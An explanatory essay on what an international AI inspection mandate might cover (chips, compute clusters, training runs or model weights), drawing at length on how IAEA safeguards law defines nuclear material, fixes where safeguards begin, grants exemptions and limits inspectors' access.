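# What AI inspectors would inspect: chips, clusters, training runs or model weights, and the lesson of nuclear material

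## What is a safeguarded object, and why does an inspection mandate need one?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, checks that states use their civil nuclear plants for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors visit reactors and fuel factories, measure and sample the uranium and plutonium there, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites agency figures showing that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals.

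As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, scholars and politicians have asked whether inspectors could do similar work at AI companies, so that governments that agree to limit AI could check whether the others comply. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among those who have looked to the IAEA as a model. In September 2026, a candidate to lead the United Nations called for nuclear-style regulation of AI, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

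A nuclear safeguards agreement names "nuclear material", and most of what inspectors may do depends on where that material is and what happens to it. An AI treaty would need to define its own *safeguarded object*, the thing to which an inspection right legally applies. The *inspection mandate* is the legal text that sets out what inspectors may enter, count, read, sample and ask for.

### Why the mandate has to name a thing

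Inspectors work in a foreign country under an agreement its government has signed, and that government may refuse them anything the agreement leaves out. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) accordingly defines the scope of safeguards as whatever the relevant agreement specifies. Even the agency's standing 1961 rules on how inspectors announce a visit and gain access bind a state only as far as its own agreement incorporates them.

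An inspection mandate needs a named object because a purpose, however clearly worded, leaves inspectors with nothing to count. If the purpose is to verify that nobody is building a bomb or training a forbidden AI system, any room in a laboratory might be relevant. Inspectors could demand to see every room, and the host could reply that none of them matters. Naming an object settles most of these disputes in advance. Inspectors may go where the object is or should be, read the records that track it, and report any mismatch between the two.

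An example shows how much the choice of object matters. Suppose two treaties have an identically worded purpose, to verify that nobody trains an AI model above an agreed size. Each sends an inspector to the same data centre, which has a storeroom, a hall full of servers and an office where engineers schedule computing jobs. The first treaty's inspection rights apply to AI chips, the processors that do the computing, while the second's apply to training runs, the computations that produce a model.

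A data centre operator might keep 3,000 undeclared chips boxed in a storeroom while running a training job twice the permitted size in the server hall, on chips it declared correctly. Under a treaty that covers chips, an inspector can open the storeroom, count the boxes and compare the serial numbers with the declaration. But the same inspector would count the right number of processors in the server hall and file a clean report on it. Under a treaty that covers training runs, an inspector can find the oversized job by asking for the job schedule, but has no ground for entering the storeroom because nothing there is computing anything.

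### What the IAEA's agreements attach to

Nuclear law could have settled on some other object. The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, authorises safeguards on materials, services, equipment, facilities and information, and different agreements cover different parts of that list. The oldest kind still in use, the item-specific agreement, names individual items, such as a reactor that one country sold to another or a stock of heavy water. Inspectors verify that the state does not use those items for any military purpose. A second reactor next door falls outside their mandate if the agreement does not mention it and no safeguarded material passes through it.

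After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, most states moved to a broader form of safeguards, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into weapons. Another IAEA document describes this move as a shift of emphasis from particular facilities to the whole fuel cycle, with inspectors verifying material at chosen strategic points. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). "Nuclear material" covers source material (uranium and thorium) and special fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

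Changing the safeguarded object also changed what counts as a breach. In the glossary's terms, a state with an item-specific agreement breaks it by putting a listed item to military use. A state with a comprehensive agreement diverts material by removing it from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Missing material is therefore a problem for the state even if inspectors find no weapon.

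An Additional Protocol is a further agreement that widens both what a state must report and where inspectors may go. It follows a model (INFCIRC/540) that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997. A state with one must, for example, supply information about its uranium mines and admit inspectors at short notice to places it has not declared as nuclear sites. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements of some kind in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols.

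Saudi Arabia has recently signed a comprehensive agreement without a Protocol, and its case shows how closely inspectors' access depends on the wording of an agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters story of November 2026, describes a US-Saudi safeguards text that awaits approval by the IAEA's Board. The text would give inspectors access to any place on a "covered site", with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there and at least 24 hours' notice otherwise. Saudi Arabia would confine uranium enrichment and reprocessing to covered sites. This right of access would not cover a suspicious building outside these sites. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the outcome "very satisfactory" but acknowledged that the Protocol provides more access.

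None of these texts gives the IAEA power to punish. As Wasil explains, it inspects, weighs the evidence and reports, and it refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.

Arms control is a different tradition of nuclear inspection, in which the inspected object is the weapon itself. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) separates it from the IAEA's task. The IAEA checks that civil programmes inside a state stay civil, while in arms control states check one another's compliance with agreed limits on weapons or tests. Panda objects that people who apply the nuclear analogy to AI often conflate the two. When they write about monitoring the computing power inside a country, they usually have the IAEA in mind, and its inspections depend more heavily on how a material is defined.

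### The nuclear fuel cycle

Nuclear material passes through a chain of plants, and where it stands in the chain determines how close it is to a weapon.

Uranium begins as ore in a *mine*. A *mill* crushes the ore and leaches out the uranium, producing a powder of uranium oxides called yellowcake. A *conversion* plant purifies the powder and, for most reactor fuel, turns it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. The next step, *enrichment*, uses this gas. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of the same element with a different atomic mass) that splits most readily in a reactor. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors. The same kind of centrifuge can raise it to the roughly 90 per cent that bomb-makers want.

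A *fuel fabrication* plant turns the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes. In the *reactor*, the uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the remaining uranium absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. *Reprocessing* dissolves the used fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a weapon. Many countries skip reprocessing and store the used fuel whole.

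Inspectors track the material along this chain through *material accountancy*, checking that opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, equals closing stock. How large a discrepancy should worry them depends on two measures. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. *Conversion time* is the estimated time a state would need to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and it is far shorter for separated plutonium than for yellowcake. Paragraph 34 of INFCIRC/153 sets the *starting point* for the full safeguards procedures, which is further along the chain than the mine.

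### The AI supply chain

AI has a chain of its own, which starts in a factory and ends in a service that people use.

In *chip fabrication*, a plant prints billions of microscopic switches onto discs of silicon. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists. In *packaging*, another plant cuts the discs into pieces and joins them to fast memory on a shared base. The result is an *AI chip*, a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

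The chips go to a *data centre*, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. A *compute cluster* is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one job. It may occupy part of a data centre, fill a whole one, or span several buildings.

A *training run* is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. In the simplest form, software feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. The term also covers later, often smaller computations such as fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

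The usual measure of a run's size is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. The two are connected by a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

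An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. If 10,000 of them ran for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 per cent of that peak, they would perform 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A cluster half the size would reach the same total in twice the time, so inspectors cannot work out the size of a run from the number of chips in a building alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computing resources for training frontier models doubled roughly every six months over a decade, an increase of about a millionfold.

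Training produces a set of *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and the copies work as well as the original. In *deployment*, the developer or a customer loads the weights onto AI chips and uses the model to answer questions, write software or run other programs. Engineers call this use *inference*. Inference often happens far from where the training happened, although the same cluster can do both.

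### Four candidates and no treaty

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty provides for inspectors. The presidents of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, met in Washington on 25 September but reached no binding agreement on AI, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. They did plan a communication channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, according to the Reuters account in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In late November, at Shenzhen, the presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that would work in practice.

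The writing on verification is well ahead of the diplomacy. In November 2026 alone, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that governments can constrain frontier development in ways open to independent audit, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the US and China could cooperate to check each other's commitments. A few authors have also published draft treaties.

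Much of this work starts from what a verifier would like to know. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list is typical: how many AI chips are in use, how much energy they draw, where they are, what data and methods went into training, whether developers follow their declared protocols, and which industries use a system. These are facts about several different things, and a mandate would still have to name the thing whose presence gives an inspector the right to come in and ask. The four main candidates are chips, clusters, training runs and model weights.

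An *advanced chip* is a manufactured object. Wasil describes proposals for an international body that would monitor such chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. A *compute cluster* is an installation made up of chips and the connections that let them work as one machine, and inspection rights would apply to the whole installation. A *training run* is an event with a start and a finish. The Advisory Board outlines a reporting scheme based on training runs, in which developers give notice before they train a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check for that notice before they grant access. *Model weights* are information, and a mandate that named them would cover any machine that held a copy.

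## How does nuclear law define the material and fix where safeguards begin?

Nuclear law uses two rules to determine what inspectors may count. One defines which substances are nuclear material, and the other sets the point at which a particular quantity becomes subject to accounting. Uranium can therefore be nuclear material for months before inspectors have the right to measure it.

### The two lists in Article XX

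Article XX of the IAEA's Statute defines nuclear material in two lists. *Source material* is uranium with its natural mixture of isotopes, uranium depleted in uranium-235 (the leftover of enrichment), and thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into a fissionable form of uranium. Each counts whether it is a metal, an alloy, a chemical compound or a concentrate. *Special fissionable material* is plutonium-239, uranium-233 (the form made from thorium), uranium enriched in isotope 235 or 233, and any material containing one of these.

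Article XX defines the material by its composition alone. It sets no minimum quantity and makes no reference to the owner's intentions, so a gram of plutonium in a university laboratory qualifies just as a tonne at a reprocessing plant does. Uranium counts as enriched if its share of the lighter isotopes exceeds the natural ratio, so the definition covers uranium at 0.8 per cent as well as uranium at 90 per cent. It also covers a used fuel rod, because the rod contains some plutonium.

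The Statute allows its lists of substances to be updated. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the agency between its annual conferences, may add materials to either list and set the concentration at which a mixture counts as source material. This avoids amending the Statute itself, which would take a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. But under paragraph 112 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, a substance added after a state's agreement has come into force is covered by that agreement only once the state accepts the addition. This requirement removes most of the time the Board's route would save, and it means the same substance could be nuclear material in one country but not in another.

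### Paragraphs 33 and 34

Under the older, item-specific agreements, a material's history mattered more than its place in the fuel cycle. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the rulebook behind many of those agreements, places uranium under safeguards if, for example, a supplier provided it under a project agreement or a safeguarded reactor used it. Plutonium made from safeguarded fuel is covered too. A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, wherever it came from, so it has to fix where safeguards begin by a point in the fuel cycle rather than by the material's history.

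The IAEA's model agreement sets where safeguards begin in two paragraphs. Under paragraph 33, safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing. The exclusion is based on the activity, so it covers any material in a mine or mill for as long as the material stays there.

Paragraph 34 has three parts. Parts (a) and (b) cover material that contains uranium or thorium but has not yet reached the stage described in part (c). Under part (a), a state that exports such material, directly or through another country, to a non-nuclear-weapon state (under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, any state except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) must tell the IAEA its quantity, composition and destination. Under part (b), a state that imports such material must report its quantity and composition. Neither duty applies if the material is for a specifically non-nuclear use, such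 as ceramics.

Parts (a) and (b) apply earlier in production than the definition of nuclear material does, since they cover anything containing uranium or thorium. A March 2015 analysis republished by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, gives phosphates, mineral sands, coal and rare earth ores as examples. A shipment of any of these must be reported if the buyer intends to extract the uranium for nuclear use. The report notifies the IAEA of the shipment but does not give it the right to count or sample the cargo.

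Under part (c), full safeguards begin when nuclear material is "of a composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication or for being isotopically enriched" and leaves the plant or the process stage that produced it. They also begin when material of that quality, or from any later stage, is imported. From then on, the state must keep accounts of the material and report changes, and inspectors may verify them.

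Part (c) gives no purity figure and names no chemical. Uranium goes through half a dozen chemical forms between the mill and the enrichment plant, so somebody has to decide which is the first "suitable" one.

### Does yellowcake count as nuclear material?

Official documents differ on whether yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, counts as source material. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), interprets INFCIRC/153 as excluding it. The IAEA's glossary treats ore concentrate as source material. According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status, so the answer has to come from the safeguards agreement.

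Paragraph 112 adopts the Statute's definition but excludes "ore or ore residue" from source material. Yellowcake is neither, because ore is the rock that goes into the mill, residue is what remains after the uranium has been extracted, and yellowcake is the product. Article XX also expressly lists uranium in the form of a "concentrate" as source material, and paragraph 112 does not exclude concentrates. The Australian reading stretches the exception for ore and residue to cover yellowcake.

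So yellowcake is nuclear material that has usually not reached the starting point. If it were outside the definition, the IAEA could bring it under safeguards only if the Board decided to do so and each state accepted the decision. Because it is inside the definition, only paragraphs 33 and 34 exempt it from full accountancy, and "suitable" is open to interpretation.

### One batch from ore to uranium hexafluoride

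Suppose a Canadian mine digs up ore holding 20 tonnes of natural uranium. Canada has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the mining company Cameco refines uranium concentrates at Blind River and ships the product to a conversion plant at Port Hope, both in Ontario.

*In the mine*, ore is outside the safeguards system because paragraph 112 excludes it from source material and paragraph 33 separately exempts mining. Canada does not have to report the ore under its comprehensive agreement, although its Additional Protocol requires it to describe its mines. In domestic law, *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy*, from Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, also excludes uranium that occurs naturally in rock or soil.

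*At the mill*, workers pack the yellowcake into drums. The uranium is now nuclear material, but it is not entered in the accounts if its purity is ordinary. If the mill sold the drums to a Japanese power company, Canada would report the quantity, composition and destination, and Japan would report what arrived. This batch is going to Ontario, and the comprehensive agreement does not require Canada to report a domestic shipment at this stage. Inspectors have no routine right to open the drums.

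*At the refinery*, drums stored in the yard are not yet in the accounts. Under the arrangement that has applied in Canada since 2003, a drum enters the accounts when a worker adds it to the production line. Paragraph 107 of the model agreement classes this as an increase in stock through "receipts at the starting point of safeguards". Acid then dissolves the powder from the drum, and a solvent separates the uranium from its impurities, leaving a purified solution of uranyl nitrate. Further processing turns this into uranium trioxide, another powder. Once the uranium is in the accounts, Canada must report every change in the stock, batch by batch, within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Inspectors may compare those reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements.

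Staff at the Port Hope conversion plant measure the uranium trioxide that arrives from Blind River. If their figure differs from Blind River's, they record the difference separately in their accounts. The plant converts the trioxide into uranium hexafluoride and fills steel cylinders with it. Inspectors may weigh some of the cylinders and seal them, so that on the next visit they need only check that the seals are intact.

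*For export to an enrichment plant*, the batch needs advance notice. The threshold for this is one *effective kilogram*, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so that 25 kilograms at 20 per cent also make one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2 × 0.2). For natural uranium the multiplier is 0.0001:

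20,000 kg × 0.0001 = 2 effective kilograms

Canada therefore has to notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the cylinders for shipping. The agency may send inspectors to identify the contents and seal them, but it must not delay the transfer.

### How the starting point moved

Thirty years earlier, the same batch would have passed through Blind River without being recorded for safeguards. *Canadian Experience with the Implementation of Article 34 (c)* (Owen-Whitred, Burton and Qureshi, 2015), written by three officials of the Canadian regulator, reports that from 1972 to 2003 the IAEA applied the clause only to chemical forms that a fuel factory or enrichment plant could use immediately, such as uranium dioxide and uranium hexafluoride. Uranium trioxide needs another chemical step first, so a refinery that made only uranium trioxide was not under safeguards.

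If safeguards start only at the end of the conversion process, inspectors can miss uranium diverted earlier. The IAEA's 2017 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* lists the conversion of undeclared feed into undeclared product as one of the two main things inspectors look for at such a plant. If a plant takes in 1,100 tonnes of uranium, puts 1,000 in declared cylinders and secretly removes 100, an inspector whose accounts begin at the cylinders will find 1,000 tonnes both in the records and in the cylinders. Only a measurement earlier in the process would provide another figure to compare with that total. The guide suggests up to eight measuring points for a plant that makes low-enriched uranium products, starting with the feed as it arrives.

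To change paragraph 34(c), the IAEA would have had to negotiate separately with well over a hundred states. Each state has its own agreement, and under paragraph 23 of the IAEA's model agreement, every amendment needs the consent of both parties. Any state that preferred the existing wording could have kept it by declining.

The agency instead changed its reading of the existing sentence. In 2003 an internal document, Policy Paper 18, moved the starting point of safeguards back to purified uranyl nitrate. The wording allows this reading, because after solvent extraction the uranium is already as pure as fuel-makers need and only its chemical form has to change. Paragraph 34(c) also mentions the "process stage" as an alternative to the plant, so safeguards may begin partway through a plant. According to the Stimson Center analysis, the change applied to non-nuclear-weapon states that had both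 a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

At Blind River the new starting point was even earlier, where drums of yellowcake enter the production line. According to the 2017 guide, uranyl nitrate is a liquid moving through pipes, and if accounting for it at that stage would be impractical or too expensive, safeguards begin further upstream, for instance at the input of concentrate. The refinery came under IAEA safeguards for the first time, but the tens of thousands of drums stored on the site did not. A Canadian performance report for 2004–05, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, records that verification had grown to include facilities with no earlier safeguards requirements, and that the regulator was developing a new approach for refining and conversion sites.

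#### Policy Paper 21

Meanwhile mills were producing purer concentrate. *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate* (2013), a conference paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, surveyed production around the world and asked whether this meant safeguards should extend back to the mills. According to the Stimson Center analysis, some suppliers were advertising concentrate as pure enough to make fuel from directly. If that was true, such concentrate met paragraph 34(c) under any interpretation. The analysis also gives a second motive, which is that several states with secret weapons programmes had obtained uranium as ore or yellowcake, the forms under the weakest international controls.

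The IAEA's Policy Paper 21 applies full safeguards to high-purity uranium concentrates and to some uranium-bearing solutions. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Activities Related to IAEA Policy Paper 21* (Moran, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the IAEA judges purity by maximum impurity limits taken from an industrial standard for uranium dioxide powder, which factories press and bake into fuel pellets. ASTM publishes that standard and a looser one for ordinary yellowcake, the *Standard Specification for Uranium Ore Concentrate*, which requires at least 65 per cent uranium by mass and sets its own impurity limits. A mill can therefore satisfy its customers with concentrate that is much less pure than the powder standard requires.

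Accounts of when Policy Paper 21 took effect differ by more than a year. Mei, Lockwood and LaMontagne (2015), in *Implications of IAEA Policy Paper 21 for the Nuclear Industry*, date its publication to December 2013. Moran and colleagues, who work for the American regulator, record that the IAEA told the United States about it in June 2014 and asked whether any American material met the test. The Canadian officials date the start of the new phase to 2014. Yet the Stimson Center analysis, from March 2015, still describes the paper as under consideration. The officials who had to carry out the policy are more reliable on this, so the paper dates from December 2013 and took effect in dealings with states during 2014. Because it is an internal document, it was not ratified and has no date of entry into force, which may explain the confusion.

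The paper meant work and expense for producers. A mill whose concentrate passes the test has to keep accounts of its nuclear material, and its government needs the rules and staff to collect them and report to the IAEA. Mei and colleagues point out that the burden also falls on the IAEA, which must decide how many of its scarce inspectors to send to mills. Canada's regulator was watching closely because the country produces and imports large amounts of concentrate. The Stimson Center analysis predicted that supplier states would be displeased and that several governments would contest the paper.

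There is also a fair legal objection. Paragraph 33 exempts ore processing without mentioning purity, and a mill is an ore-processing plant even when its product is very pure. Paragraphs 33 and 34(c) are compatible if the exemption covers uranium inside the mill and 34(c) applies when the uranium leaves. That is a natural reading of "leaves the plant", but governments had not seen it when they signed. According to the Stimson Center analysis, the IAEA's defence is that policy papers are internal documents which the agency is entitled to write and apply.

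The IAEA's interpretation holds until a state successfully challenges it. Under paragraphs 20 to 22 of the agency's model agreement, a state that disagrees can call for consultations, put the question to the Board, and finally take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal whose decisions bind both sides.

In practice, the point where full safeguards procedures begin now depends on how pure the uranium is judged to be at each plant. The IAEA's 2017 guide lists purified uranium oxides and solutions as subject to full procedures, and describes yellowcake as often exempt. Full procedures begin at the latest when the uranium first meets paragraph 34(c), often at the uranyl nitrate stage, and begin earlier where the plant's layout makes that easier. The IAEA determines the point and discusses it with the national authority. Most yellowcake therefore remains outside full procedures, as the drafters left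 it in 1972, but the purest grades are now covered when they leave the mill. The wording of paragraph 34(c) has not changed, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary repeats it without adding a purity figure.

### Exemptions for small amounts and harmless uses

Even after safeguards begin, a state can have some material exempted. Under paragraphs 36 and 37 of the IAEA's model agreement, the IAEA must grant an exemption if the state asks for one and the material fits the description in those paragraphs.

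Under paragraph 36, a state may exempt gram quantities of special fissionable material in instrument sensors, recoverable nuclear material in non-nuclear products, and plutonium containing more than 80 per cent plutonium-238. This isotope gives off a lot of heat as it decays, and DFAT notes that the heat complicates bomb design.

Paragraph 37 sets ceilings for everything else. Across its whole territory a state may exempt up to:

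- 1 kilogram of special fissionable material
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, including uranium only slightly depleted
- 20 tonnes of uranium depleted to 0.5 per cent uranium-235 or below
- 20 tonnes of thorium

How much material counts towards the one-kilogram allowance depends on its type and enrichment. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment. Below 20 per cent, the weight is multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment. A state could therefore use up the allowance with about 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent, 5 kilograms at 20 per cent, or 125 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent. The two formulas give the same result at 20 per cent, so an owner gains almost nothing by keeping uranium just below that level.

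A state can have up to ten tonnes of natural uranium exempted from safeguards. By DFAT's figures, 5,640 kilograms of natural uranium can yield 25 kilograms enriched to 93 per cent, so the full allowance would yield about 44 kilograms. The exemption is tolerable because it doesn't cover enrichment. According to the IAEA's glossary, a state must bring exempted material back under safeguards before processing it or storing it with safeguarded material. A state that secretly enriched its exempted uranium would therefore be breaking the agreement.

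The same ceilings were also used to excuse whole states from most safeguards procedures, which their drafters may not have expected. From 1974, a state with less material than paragraph 37 allows, and none in a nuclear facility, could sign a *small quantities protocol* that suspended those procedures. Under the original text, the state did not have to send the IAEA an initial list of its material or let inspectors in, so the agency in effect took the state's word that it was below the ceilings. In 2005 the Board recognised this as a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text that restores both requirements. A state that has decided to build a nuclear facility can no longer use the protocol.

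### When safeguards end

Under paragraph 11, safeguards on nuclear material end once the IAEA has determined that the material has been consumed, is too dilute for any nuclear use relevant to safeguards, or cannot practicably be recovered. Uranium-235 that splits in a reactor leaves the accounts as a "nuclear loss". The reactor also makes plutonium, which enters the accounts as "nuclear production" and needs closer attention than the uranium.

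Waste is the harder case, because "practicably" depends on technology and on how badly someone wants the material. An operator may regard the uranium in a tank of sludge as worthless, but a government short of uranium would not. Under paragraph 35, if the conditions of paragraph 11 are not met but the state considers recovery impracticable or undesirable for the time being, the state and the IAEA consult on what safeguards measures to apply. According to the IAEA's glossary, the material usually moves to an account for retained waste and leaves the plant's working inventory but remains under safeguards.

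Uranium used in alloys or ceramics can also leave the safeguards system if the state and the IAEA agree that it is practicably irrecoverable. If it is recoverable, the state can ask only for an exemption, which ends when someone starts to process the material again.

### Submarines and other permitted military uses

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons, but it allows some other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Comprehensive safeguards cover only peaceful activities, so uranium in a submarine falls outside them even though it is still nuclear material as Article XX defines it.

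Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement sets out how a state can take material out of safeguards for a non-peaceful use. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity, confirm that the use breaks no other promise it has made about the material, and undertake not to make explosives from the material in the meantime. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must also tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

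The weakness of paragraph 14 is that the IAEA consents only to the procedure. The agency does not approve the military activity, and the state need not share classified knowledge of it. There is also no time limit, so a navy could keep highly enriched uranium, the kind closest to a weapon, away from inspectors for as long as the fuel stays in military service. During that time, the agency cannot check the declared figure. The IAEA's glossary mentions one outside control, that every such arrangement goes to the Board of Governors.

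### Neptunium and americium

Article XX lists particular substances rather than everything that might go into a bomb. The list includes thorium, which no one can make into a weapon without first irradiating it in a reactor. It leaves out neptunium and americium, although both are fissionable and could be used in a nuclear explosive. Reactors produce both as by-products, and a reprocessing plant can separate neptunium from used fuel or waste.

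The Board of Governors considered this gap in 1999. Article XX allowed it to declare neptunium and americium special fissionable material, but under paragraph 112 each state with an agreement already in force would then have had to accept the change. The Board did not think the danger justified a declaration, because it judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than the risk from uranium or plutonium and saw practically no risk from americium at the time.

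It set up a monitoring scheme instead, which the IAEA's glossary describes. The agency wrote to 39 states asking for voluntary reports, updated yearly, on their stocks, exports and separation of neptunium and americium. If a plant handles material containing neptunium or americium and could separate either element, inspectors may carry out *flowsheet verification*, which means confirming that the plant runs as declared. They can then judge whether a state could be accumulating a stock without having to account for every gram. The scheme is meant to assure the Board that separated quantities remain too small to matter, and to warn it in time if they grow.

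## How does the definition limit what nuclear inspectors may examine?

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but it does not let inspectors search the country for that material. On routine inspections, they visit agreed points where the operator stores or processes declared material. A building or machine matters to them because it contains nuclear material or soon will.

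### How inspectors' access follows the material

Before uranium arrives at a new plant, the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant. Under paragraph 43 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, the description covers the form, location and flow of the nuclear material, and the layout of the important equipment that uses, produces or processes it. Inspectors may visit the plant to check that the description is accurate.

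The agency then divides the plant into *material balance areas*. In each one, it must be possible to measure whatever enters or leaves and, when necessary, everything inside. Next it picks *strategic points*, where measurements, seals and cameras will together supply the information that safeguards require. Paragraph 116 describes this information as "necessary and sufficient". If the agreed points are sufficient, inspectors have no routine reason to go anywhere else, so paragraph 76 gives them access "only to the strategic points" and to the plant's records.

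In a factory that makes reactor fuel, the strategic points might be the store for incoming cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a weighing station on the pellet line, the store for finished fuel and the waste drums. An inspector may weigh or sample the uranium at these points, take duplicates of the operator's samples and watch the operator calibrate the scales. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, notes that this model agreement was also the first to give the agency an explicit right to use seals and cameras. An inspector may not run any equipment or give orders to the staff. The strategic points would not include a locked workshop across the yard that holds no uranium.

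A state can also ask for a separate material balance area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors can then measure what goes in and what comes out without studying the process in between.

Centrifuge plants are a hard case because the technology is sensitive and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The IAEA's glossary describes an arrangement called *limited frequency unannounced access* for plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less. Inspectors enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, look around, measure radiation and take samples. They are checking whether the operator is removing uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level. Routine inspection would not cover the same centrifuges while they were in crates at the factory that built them.

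Equipment does matter before uranium arrives at a plant and after it leaves. An enrichment plant is a "facility" under paragraph 106 even while it is empty, so the state must describe it before any uranium arrives. After the uranium has gone, the agency treats the plant as decommissioned only once the essential equipment has also been removed or no longer works.

Under the older item-specific agreements, by contrast, inspectors have access to the listed item itself, even if it is equipment or heavy water.

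### How quantity and form set the effort

The IAEA allocates inspectors' time according to how much material a plant holds and how quickly a state could turn it into a bomb. The significant quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's glossary. The last column gives the agency's traditional target for detecting a sudden removal.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection target |
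|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

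The quantities allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing. For enriched uranium they count only the uranium-235, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. At 90 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium, while at 4 per cent, 75 kilograms is contained in 1,875 kilograms of reactor fuel. For natural uranium, one significant quantity is ten tonnes, which is also the most that a state may have exempted under paragraph 37.

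An AI treaty would need some counterpart to conversion time, which rests on pessimistic assumptions. The estimate assumes that the state already has all the plants it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It leaves out the time to move the material and assemble the bomb.

Suppose a state removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, as oxide, the day after an inspection. It could have metal parts for a weapon ready within one to three weeks. A yearly inspection would come too late, so the agency aims to check such material about once a month. A check every three months is enough for plutonium inside used fuel, because it must be reprocessed first, and a yearly check is enough for low-enriched uranium, which must be enriched further. The monthly interval is still longer than the shortest conversion times, so a state that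 started with metal and moved right after a visit could finish the parts before the inspectors returned.

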